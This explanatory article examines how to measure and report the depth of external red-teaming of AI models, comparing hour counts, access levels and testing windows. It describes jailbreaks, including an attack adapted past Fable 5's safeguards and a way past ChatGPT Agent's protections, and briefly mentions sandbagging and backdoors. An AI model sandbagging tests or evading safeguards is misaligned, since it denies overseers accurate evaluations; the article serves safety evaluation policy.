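# How to measure and report the depth of external red-teaming of AI models

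## What external red-teaming is and what its depth means

In external red-teaming, people outside the company that built an AI model test it by deliberately trying to make the model, or the protections around it, fail. The practice comes from computer security, where organisations have long hired teams to attack their own networks before a real intruder does. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company brought in outside experts in early 2022 to test its image generator, DALL·E 2. A year later, thousands of people, many without technical training, attacked models from several companies at the Generative Red Teaming Challenge, a public event described in Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024). Developers now usually describe this work in a system card, their published report on a model's testing, abilities and risks.

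The system card is the only account of the testing that most readers will see, and it is a limited one. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in the card for Claude Fable 5 that a public competition had drawn about 1,000 hours of attacks and produced no universal jailbreak. Regulators, customers and journalists have to decide how much weight to give that result, but they cannot tell from the number of hours whether there was no universal jailbreak to find or the testers missed one.

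Safeguards are everything meant to stop harmful use of a model: the refusals that developers train into it, the classifiers (smaller programs that screen its inputs and outputs), and the monitoring of users. A jailbreak is a way to bypass them. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks one forbidden task, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that works for most or all forbidden tasks in a domain, such as cyberattacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of red-teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts universal jailbreaks with one-off cases of a model saying something toxic. Serious harm usually takes many exchanges with a model, and a universal jailbreak keeps working throughout them.

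However, the meaning of "universal jailbreak" varies. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the term can include jailbreaks that work across unrelated domains, while Anthropic's card covers only cyber tasks. A developer's claim of "no universal jailbreak" is therefore weaker or stronger depending on which meaning it intended.

### The steps of an external test

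The developer begins a test by deciding which harms it covers, what counts as a failure, and what sort of attacker the testers should imitate (the threat model). In computer security, the testers and their host agree on these points beforehand in written rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of the two fields, finds that AI red-teaming has not yet shown the same commitment to coordination between the team and its host. Scoping also includes choosing tasks, which is easy to get wrong. If a tester cannot get a model to write working ransomware, the safeguards may have held, or the model may be bad at writing ransomware. For the Fable 5 tests, Anthropic chose cyber tasks that somewhat weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest that the safeguards had held.

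After setting the scope, the developer recruits testers to match it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences and cybersecurity when recruiting testers for GPT-4, and to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL·E 3. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that no payment depends on the results.

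The developer then decides what the testers may see and change, which is their access level. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out the usual three levels:

- Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for example the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or the chance to train the model further on the testers' own data.
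- White-box access opens the whole system, including the gradients, which show how a change in any of the model's internal numbers would change its output.

These labels are less precise than they look. Charnock and colleagues count a tester as black-box even when the developer lets that tester switch off the classifiers or supplies a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. That tester is in a very different position from someone using the public product.

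The version of the model that testers receive also matters. It is often a checkpoint, a version saved during development, and the released version may behave differently. Testing a checkpoint without safeguards can show what the model could help a malicious user do, but it cannot show whether the finished safeguards work.

Testers may write their attack prompts by hand, have another AI system generate them in bulk, or mix the two. Developers describe the effort in several units, which are not interchangeable. A tester-hour is one hour of one person's work on attacking the model, whether logged at the time or estimated afterwards. An attempt is one submission or conversation in which a tester tries to produce a failure. The testing window is the calendar time between a tester's first access and the end of testing. Ten people who each work eight hours a day for five days put in 400 tester-hours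 within a five-day window. One person alone would need ten working weeks to put in as many hours, and would have far longer to think. If the ten achieve their first universal jailbreak after 60 hours of combined work, the time to break for that kind of failure is 60 tester-hours.

Someone must then grade the answers the testers collect. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the developer must decide whether an existing policy covers an answer and whether the answer violates it, and that sometimes no policy exists yet. They also expect grading to become harder as models improve, because judging whether an expert-level answer is dangerous or only looks dangerous takes more knowledge.

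Red-teaming findings should lead to repairs, which can be large. The news site CyberScoop reported that after government testers found a particularly severe jailbreak, Anthropic rebuilt its entire safeguard architecture instead of patching it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also says that government testing led to concrete security improvements at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

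Test results from before a repair don't describe the repaired system, so a careful developer has the testers try again. In an example from the Fable 5 card, the contractor Trajectory Labs had developed an attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days of work to adapt it to the launch configuration. The changes had made the attack take more work but did not prevent it, which nobody would have learned from the first round alone.

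In the last step, the report, external testers depend heavily on the developer, who normally writes the summary. Testers also can't always publish freely themselves. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The report may also come out before testing is finished. The UK institute's findings on Fable 5's safeguards appeared in the card as interim results, while testing continued at release.

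### Four kinds of outside work

Developers call several quite different activities "external testing", so the total hours spent on them don't measure any one thing.

The most familiar external red-teamers are expert teams under contract. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave firms such as Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs example tasks that it wanted the safeguards to block and asked them to bypass those safeguards. These teams are small, and the developer knows who they are and roughly how long they worked.

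Government institutes also do external red-teaming. The two that appear most often in system cards are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI's red team aims to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers strengthen their systems. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's voluntary arrangement with the two institutes began as consultation and grew into access at various stages of a model's development. Governments can also bring knowledge that companies lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment may help most in highly specialised or classified areas, but that it complements a developer's internal testing rather than replacing it.

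Bug bounties and competitions let many more people take part. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, and their skill and persistence can vary enormously. Companies first used bounties to find ordinary security holes. In March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for misuse and safety problems that would not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's competition for Fable 5, which it runs with the security company Gray Swan, has a public part and a private part for verified participants.

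Unlike other kinds of external red-teaming, capability evaluations measure what a model can do, not whether its safeguards hold. For instance, UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, on simulated computer networks, and the model took over one of the networks from start to finish in six of ten attempts. This result indicates how much damage a successful jailbreak could do, but not how hard the model would be to jailbreak.

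Safeguard testing and capability evaluation differ most clearly in what a refusal means in each. In a safeguard test, a refusal is a result, and a good one for the developer. In a capability evaluation, it hides the capability being measured, which is why OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report how many of their samples refusals compromised. The same document says that claims about capability, claims about safeguards and comparisons between models need separate set-ups.

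Not every developer separates tests of a model's capabilities from tests of its safeguards. Amazon's technical report on its Nova models (2025) uses the heading "External Red Teaming" for work in which a consulting firm, a specialist company and a university group tested the models' capabilities in biology, nuclear matters and chemistry. A reader could wrongly infer from the heading that these groups had tested Nova's safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is clearer because it puts UK AISI's capability tests and its attacks on the safeguards in separate sections, each labelled with what was tested.

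### Depth, breadth and safety

The depth of a test is how likely it was to find a serious flaw if one existed. As a conditional probability:

depth = P(the testers find a serious flaw | a serious flaw exists)

The chance that a test misses a serious flaw is 1 − depth. Charnock and colleagues use the term false negatives for dangerous capabilities that exist but remain undetected, and the term also fits undetected holes in safeguards. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and one test has a depth of 0.9 and another a depth of 0.2. The first test has a one in ten chance of missing the flaw, and the second has an eight in ten chance. If both teams miss it, both will report that they found no serious flaw.

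Depth in this sense is always relative to a kind of flaw. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. If so, a short test may be deep for obvious flaws but shallow for subtle ones, and a developer who reports that testers found no flaws should say which kinds they had a fair chance of finding.

Other sources use "depth" differently. NIST's security glossary defines *depth* as the rigour and level of detail with which an assessor applies a method, on a scale of basic, focused and comprehensive. The glossary also gives *comprehensive testing* and *focused testing* as other names for white-box and grey-box testing, so on this scale a tester goes deeper by knowing more about the inside of the system. These definitions describe what goes into a test. Rigour and access probably raise the chance of finding a flaw, but how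 much they raise it is an empirical question that a definition should not settle in advance. CNAS applies "depth" to the jailbreak itself, meaning whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.

Breadth, which NIST calls coverage, is how many kinds of harm the testers tried. Red-teamers have tended to care about this more than about depth. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, describes the field's main objective as a comprehensive view of a system's whole "harm surface". A single system card can include both a deep exercise and a broad one. For Fable 5, 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one task, the creation of ransomware. Another partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on harmful requests in three areas of cyberattack. The second exercise was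 broader, but testing methods that are already public reveals little about a flaw that only a new method would expose, and neither exercise can make up for what the other left out.

Depth is also different from safety, though system cards make the two easy to confuse. Depth is a property of the test, while safety is a property of the model and its safeguards in actual use. A shallow test of an unsafe model may find no failures, while a deep test will find many, but the model becomes safer only if the developer fixes them. Even an accurate report can leave important questions about safety unanswered, as happened with Fable 5. CNAS recounts that within days of the model's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic called this a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If Anthropic was right, its statement that the public competition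 had produced no universal jailbreak was still accurate. The government was nevertheless worried enough to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public altogether.

Readers cannot measure depth directly from a system card, so they judge it by other signs, and they disagree about which ones to trust. Some count hours and testers. Others look at the access and calendar time that testers had, or at how long the safeguards held before someone broke them. Still others would accept none of these figures without a full record and an independent judge to review it. They disagree about what a reported hour contains, how findings grow with more testers and time, what people can conclude about the released model from a test without serious findings, and whether outsiders can check what developers publish.

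## The case for counting hours and testers

Effort is one of the few things about a red-teaming exercise that anyone can count before it produces results. A developer can promise that outsiders will spend 2,000 tester-hours attacking a model, and a regulator can hold it to that promise whether the testers find ten jailbreaks or none. A developer can't make the same kind of promise about results, because a time to break exists only once somebody has broken the safeguards, and the number of flaws that testers find depends partly on how many the model had. If a regulator rewarded developers for short lists of flaws, the easiest way to comply would be to test less. Requiring a minimum number of hours avoids that incentive.

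Hours from different teams can also be added together. If three teams spend 300, 150 and 50 hours on the same model, the total is 500 hours, but there is no obvious way to add one team's "limited progress" to another's "no universal jailbreak". A rule can set a minimum total, and readers can compare the total with that of the previous release.

Effort is also related to depth. Testers who spend no time on a model will find nothing, and with the same people and access, extra time cannot lower the chance of finding a serious flaw. Each added hour may raise that chance by less than the one before, but a report of "no serious flaw" still means something different after 20 hours than after 5,000, and readers cannot tell which it was unless they are given the hours.

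The number of testers adds information that hours leave out. Forty people who work ten hours each have probably tried a wider range of ideas than one person who works 400, because they know different things, so people who favour counting usually want both figures.

### Person-days in penetration testing

Computer security firms have long priced their testing by time. In a penetration test, a client hires specialists to break into its systems within agreed limits. The client lists what the testers may attack, such as internet addresses, web applications and types of user account. The firm estimates how many person-days the list will take (a person-day is one tester's work for one day) and multiplies that by a daily rate. For example, if a firm charged $1,500 per person-day and expected two testers to need five days each, it would quote ten person-days, or $15,000. A client who could pay for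 only six person-days would have to shorten the list or accept a more superficial test, and both sides would know this before signing.

Security testing standards give less detail about effort than price quotes do. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide written by practitioners, advises firms to estimate time from their experience of similar tests and add 20% as padding, but it does not specify how many days a thorough test takes. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. The tester must be qualified and organisationally independent, but there is no minimum number of days. The European Union's rules for attack exercises at important financial firms require the active phase to last at least twelve weeks, measured in calendar time rather than person-days.

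Penetration testing only partly supports the case for counting hours and testers. It shows that two organisations can agree on an amount of effort, price it and check afterwards that the testers delivered it, but the main standards do not treat that amount as proof that a test was good. Effort is also easier to estimate in penetration testing than in AI red-teaming. A firm that has tested a hundred web applications knows roughly how long the next one will take, whereas a new AI model may have safeguards that nobody outside the developer has seen, and the developer may change them during the test.

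### The figures developers have published

AI developers report their red-teaming effort irregularly and in changing units. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o gave a headcount of more than 100 external red-teamers. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and stress-test its protections, especially those for spoken input and output.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported more than 5,000 hours of work from over 400 external testers and experts, an average of roughly twelve and a half hours each. The total combines several campaigns on subjects including violent attack planning, jailbreaks, biological weapons and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Some testers worked on an internal platform, while others attacked the finished product in ChatGPT.

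Other figures in the same card use different units. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, had more than 70 of its own security and safety experts attack GPT-5 over several weeks, and used an automated tool to extend the tests to almost a million conversations. OpenAI gives no hours for Microsoft's work and does not make clear whether the 70 experts are among the 400 testers. To work out the total effort on GPT-5, a reader would have to combine hours, weeks, people and conversations.

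The 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 does not give the number of participants in its public competition. Anthropic estimates that the roughly 100,000 attempts amounted to about 1,000 hours. Contestants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, a different model with similar safeguards, and found two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and produced no successful jailbreaks, but Anthropic does not report the hours spent on it.

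OpenAI's recent cards describe human testing by the number of organisations, and automated testing by computing time. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that four private red-teaming organisations had tested the model and its safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. (A GPU-hour is one hour of running time on one AI chip, here converted to the equivalent on Nvidia's A100.) OpenAI describes its safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. That may be true, but the card doesn't give the four organisations' hours or number of testers, so readers can't compare their work with the 5,000 hours for GPT-5.

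OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again mentions four private organisations, along with an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours of automated testing. The figure two months earlier was 700,000, but the new one covers only one measured portion of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI adds that its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing. Even machine time, which a computer can log exactly, is hard to compare between releases when a developer changes what it counts.

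The short summaries that accompany a release can contain even less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" without giving the amount of testing. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, states that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but not how long anyone had looked for one.

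| Model and date of card | External testers | Human hours | Other measures of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | More than 100 people | No headline figure | None in the headline |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Over 400 people | More than 5,000 | Microsoft: more than 70 experts, almost a million conversations |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | No headcount for the competition | About 1,000 in the public competition, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts in public; 2,000 submissions in private |
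| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private organisations | None given for their work | Over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated testing by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private organisations | None given for their work | About 200,000 GPU-hours of automated testing by OpenAI, a partial count |

Supporters of counting can fairly reply that developers created these gaps and that a rule could close them. It could require developers to publish the number of people and hours for each external team, along with the model and subject they worked on. Much of this information should already exist, because anyone who pays testers by the hour has invoices. Anthropic, for example, has continued its private competition on Fable 5 as an hourly-paid engagement. Publishing the figures would take little effort and would allow comparisons that the current cards do not.

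### Cumulative Red-Team Hours

Even complete figures would treat an hour from an amateur with a chat window the same as an hour from a government specialist who can see inside the model. The most developed attempt to correct for this comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. It borrows from Basel III, the banking rules that regulators wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. Under those rules, a bank multiplies each of its assets by a weight for how risky it is, and the weighted total determines how much capital the bank must hold. Mehta proposes a similar calculation for testing, called Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH):

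CRTH(m) = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

Here *m* is the model and *i* stands for each evaluator in turn. The number of hours that evaluator spent is *h*. The weight ι (iota) represents the evaluator's independence from the developer and lies above 0 and no higher than 1. The weight α (alpha) represents access, for which Mehta suggests four values:

| Access | Weight (α) |
|---|---|
| Full access to the model's weights and internals | 1.0 |
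| Permission to train the model further (fine-tuning) | 0.7 |
| A programming interface (API) with raised usage limits | 0.4 |
| Black-box use of an API only | 0.2 |

To calculate CRTH, a regulator multiplies the three numbers for each evaluator and adds up the products. In Mehta's example, three groups test an imaginary research agent that a developer uses internally. The developer's red team spends 1,200 hours with full access but has an independence of only 0.3, which gives 360 weighted hours. An external contractor spends 400 hours with an independence of 0.7 and permission to fine-tune, which gives 196. A national AI safety institute spends 80 hours with full independence and an API with raised limits, which gives 32. The groups logged 1,680 hours in all, but the CRTH is 588.

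The proposal treats a low total as a sign that much about the model remains uncertain, and so calls for a larger "buffer" of safety measures. In the example, the most consequential systems need at least 1,000 weighted hours, so this one counts as under-tested. It also scores badly on separate measures of how much damage it could do and how consistently it behaves under pressure. The developer must therefore restrict the agent's network connections, stop giving it new users or tools, suspend its ability to write to a software pipeline until an audit, and pay for more hours of independent evaluation, which also raise the CRTH.

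To make up the shortfall of 412 weighted hours, the internal team would need about 1,370 more hours and the contractor about 840. The institute would need 1,030 at its current access, but only 412 if the developer gave it access to the model's internals. A developer in a hurry would therefore have a reason to improve independent testers' access, which a rule based on raw hours would not provide.

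Mehta claims only that people know less about a model that nobody has tested. CRTH does not measure how safe a model is, and a heavily tested model is not always safer than a lightly tested one. The proposal covers only systems that developers use inside their own companies, though the paper describes an extension to public releases as a natural second phase. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, since neither of the US agencies suggested to run it can currently compel developers to report.

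### What happens when a weight changes

To apply the formula to the kinds of testing that appear in system cards, suppose three groups test a new model. A bug bounty attracts 1,000 hours of black-box attacks, and its independence is 0.5 because the developer sets the rules and the prizes. A fully independent government institute spends 60 hours with raised API limits. The developer's internal team spends 500 hours with full access and has an independence of 0.2. All the numbers except the access weights are invented. The last two columns show the result if the weight for black-box access were 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2.

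| Team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours | Black-box weight of 0.1 | Black-box weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Government institute | 60 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Internal team | 500 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,560 | | | 224 | 174 | 274 |

With the suggested weights, the bounty and the internal team tie at 100 weighted hours. Lowering the black-box weight to 0.1 puts the internal team well ahead, and raising it to 0.3 puts the bounty ahead by the same margin, even though the amount of testing hasn't changed. The internal team's hours are not external red-teaming, so a reader interested only in outside work should subtract them, which reduces the total from 224 weighted hours to 124.

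This sensitivity matters because nobody has measured what the weights should be. Mehta calls the access weights illustrative placeholders, to be calibrated in a pilot. An hour with full internals is plausibly worth more than a black-box hour, but the paper contains no evidence that it is worth exactly five times as much, and the ratio may well depend on the kind of flaw.

The independence weights have just as much influence. In Mehta's example, giving every team full access would raise the total only to 720, still below the minimum. Raising the internal team's independence weight from 0.3 to 0.65 would bring the total to 1,008, and the system would pass with no additional testing. Whoever assigns that weight could therefore decide the outcome, so that person should not work for the developer.

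In the paper's text, CRTH is weighted by the red-teamers' independence, capability and access level, but the formula omits capability, which could change the ranking more than either of the other weights. Suppose the invented example included a capability weight of 0.2 for the average bounty participant, 1.0 for the institute and 0.6 for the internal team. The bounty would fall from 100 weighted hours to 20 and the internal team from 100 to 60, while the institute would stay at 24 and overtake the bounty.

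Differences in skill this large are plausible. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The formula would reflect the testers' unusually good access but not their experience. It may leave out skill deliberately, because skill is hard to score. A regulator could use a team's qualifications or its past success against other models, but qualifications are a weak guide to skill, and relying on past success would favour established firms over newcomers.

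Most current system cards do not contain enough information to calculate a CRTH. If the GPT-5 testers were all fully independent, their 5,000 hours would count as 1,000 weighted hours with black-box access and 5,000 with full internals. The real figure is presumably between the two, or lower if some testers were not fully independent. To narrow the range, a reader would need to know the hours, the testers' access and their relationship with the developer for each campaign, but the headline total gives only the combined hours.

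### Repetition and padding

Critics most often object that raw totals reward repetition. If ten teams each spend 100 hours on the same well-known attacks, they add 1,000 hours to the total but may learn little more than the first team did. A developer that needs to reach a minimum number of hours could buy the cheapest available, which are likely to be repetitive.

Mehta anticipates this and proposes a discount for duplicated coverage, meaning hours that evaluators spend on parts of a system that others have already exhausted. The discount is meant to make CRTH reward breadth of testing and quality of evaluators over volume. If half of the 1,000 bounty hours in the invented example repeated earlier work and were fully discounted, the bounty would contribute 50 weighted hours instead of 100. Mehta leaves the size of the discount to the pilot, so there is no formula yet.

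The discount addresses the complaint in principle, but it would need exceptions. Repeating an old attack is worthwhile when the safeguards have changed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to see whether any had started working again, and found no material regressions. Trajectory Labs did get an older attack past the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, but only after adapting it. The discount should therefore count an attack on a changed system as new coverage. It should also allow for chance, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

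Deliberate padding is harder to deal with. Mehta acknowledges that developers would have direct incentives to improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks did when they chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models. The paper's remedies include standard tables for assigning factors, publication of both the developer's own score and a standardised one, and third-party audits. Most of these apply to the measure of how much damage a system could do. For CRTH, the main protection is that a low total brings stricter controls, so a developer gains nothing by testing too little. A developer could still do a lot of testing that is unlikely to find anything.

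To apply the discount and catch padding, an auditor would need to know what each team tried, which version of the system it tested, and what earlier teams had covered. Total hours don't include this information, so a regulator that adopted CRTH would have to collect much more information.

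## The case for judging access and calendar time

People who judge depth by access and calendar time look first at what the testers could see and change, what the developer told them about the model, and how many days they had. They think these conditions limit what testers can find, no matter how many hours the testers work.

Call a serious flaw *reachable* if the testers could find it with the access and time they have. Depth then has two factors:

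depth = P(the flaw is reachable) × P(the testers find it | it is reachable)

Extra hours of the same work raise only the second factor. If testers can reach only six in ten serious flaws through a chat window, their test has a depth of at most 0.6, whether they work 1,000 hours or 10,000. Cumulative Red-Team Hours instead weights hours by access, so five black-box hours can make up for one hour with full internals.

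Black-box testing is more limited for some flaws than for others. Outsiders carry out jailbreaks through the product itself, so a black-box tester could in principle find any of them, but in practice nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, is much harder to find this way. Charnock and colleagues argue that black-box testers would struggle to detect one even if the developer gave them the full training data.

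Testers who cannot see inside a model may also miss sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly on a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that its test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. If so, more hours of the same testing would not have revealed it.

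Calendar time matters because much of the work has to happen in order. Evaluators design a test or adapt an old one, build the software to run it, fix the bugs, run the test, read the results and often run it again. A bug or an unnoticed refusal can make a model look less capable than it is, and evaluators may discover this only when they read the first results. A large team with only two days could try many existing attacks at once, but it would have little chance to learn from a failed run and build something new.

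Further analysis can also change a finding. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI initially thought that attackers could not exploit them, but after studying them more, it found a way past the protections, and its attack worked about half the time.

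According to Uuk, outside evaluators widely share the view that the thoroughness of an evaluation correlates closely with the length of access. The support for this is statements by METR and the US and UK institutes, rather than a comparison of short and long tests of the same model. Evaluators have an interest in longer access, but they are also best placed to know when they ran out of time.

### Model access, information and time

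Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects. The first, model access, ranges from black-box to white-box. Grey-box access can make measurements more precise. If evaluators can see the probability of each possible next word, they can estimate how often a model would give a certain answer without asking it hundreds of times. Training the model on their own data can also bring out behaviours that ordinary prompts miss. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal activity directly, for example to look for patterns associated with lying.

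The evidence for white-box testing comes mainly from open models, whose internals anyone can download. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted such testing on closed models. Its advantage for closed commercial models is therefore plausible but largely extrapolated from open ones.

The second aspect is information, which the paper divides into four types: training data, the set-up of the released product, the developer's own test results, and safeguards. For each type, a developer can disclose a minimal, substantial or comprehensive amount. For internal test results, a minimal disclosure is an assurance, such as the one OpenAI gave METR during the GPT-5 work that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and a comprehensive one includes full reports and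 red-teaming transcripts. Such details help testers find gaps in the developer's work and interpret their own results. Testers who know the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), for instance, can better judge whether a model failed to answer because it lacked the ability or because it was following instructions.

Time is the third aspect, and it affects the value of the other two. Testers with one week are unlikely to read hundreds of pages of the developer's internal results. Richer information or deeper model access can partly make up for a short testing period, because testers understand their results sooner and need fewer samples. Even so, Charnock and colleagues conclude that the three aspects do not appear to be substitutes for one another.

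### Access levels AL1 to AL3

The paper combines the three aspects into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box use, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch classifiers on and off | Training on the testers' own data, control over how the model selects words, word probabilities, and classifier responses | Full view of the model's internals, custom training objectives, and direct access to the classifiers |
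| Training data | Topics included and excluded, and areas covered by safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer selected them |
| Product set-up | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal tests | Assurances about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
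| Safeguards | List of safeguards, their design and their measured performance | Nothing further | Classifier thresholds, safety training data, and rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

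Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Despite its name, "best practice" is the lowest of the three and means what developers already accept as good practice. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach of the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the US and UK institutes parts of it, including classifier scores and details of how their safeguards work.

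Testing time does little to distinguish the levels. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum, although the paper describes AL2's testing windows as longer. It also describes AL1 testers as lacking the time to rerun tests or design new ones, but elsewhere treats 20 business days as enough to do both. A developer that claims "AL2 access" should therefore still report how many days testers had.

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Uuk recommends that evaluators receive the model both with and without its safeguards, so that the tests also cover the remaining risk.

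### Leaks and staff time

Deeper access creates security risks. Testers who learn where a classifier fails could leak that knowledge to attackers. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers might accidentally carry one company's secrets to another, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

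Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can control most of these risks. Testers can do much grey-box and some white-box work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Developers can also issue temporary accounts, log what testers do, limit each person to the information they need, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on site. Other industries already use such measures for inspections and audits. The comparison with, say, a bank audit is imperfect, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Charnock and colleagues also concede that more advanced tools for testing a model without exposing its secrets are not yet efficient or convenient enough for reliable use at scale.

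The other burden falls on the developer's staff, who must set up the access, answer questions and oversee the testers, often just before a release, when they are busiest. The authors suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and adopting shared standards so that the two sides have less to negotiate. These steps would reduce the burden, but a longer testing window could still delay a release. It could also leave testers with an outdated checkpoint, because a model may change considerably in 20 business days.

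### The benchmark of 20 business days

The figure of 20 business days appears in two documents. One is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests. Its example is "a period of at least 20 business days", which it calls "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

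Signatories are firmly obliged only to provide appropriate time, so one could argue that a particular risk or method needs less than the example. The wording is therefore looser than the minimal requirement Charnock and colleagues describe. Under the same appendix, signatories should also provide adequate computing power, staffing and engineering support, and access to internals "as appropriate".

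Appendix 3.5 extends these conditions to independent external evaluators and allows two exceptions to the duty to use them. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, allowing for a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk, and must have no known differences likely to make it materially more dangerous. The second exception applies if the developer searches early (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

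The other document is AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluators are measuring. It states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" for the various stages of work on "substantially novel systems". The words "often" and "substantially novel" leave room for a shorter test of a minor update. Neither AEF-1 nor the Code sets a fixed minimum length for every test. AEF-1 describes what evaluators tend to need, and the Code describes what a developer should consider appropriate.

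SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for one version of the model close to the one the public will use and another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports disclose the access window and the configurations it tested. If SecureBio considers its access insufficient, it says so and describes the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. Readers can then see whether the testers thought they had a fair chance, which they couldn't learn from a total of hours.

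### How long testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists testing windows and quotes developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled the list from research by Claude Opus 4.6, with spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to check the originals, so it is best used as a guide. The list includes only tests with a published or approximate duration, which may not be typical, and ends with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The last two rows below come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and news reports about Claude Mythos 5.1.

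| Model and release | Outside testers | Testing window | Approximate working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6–8 |
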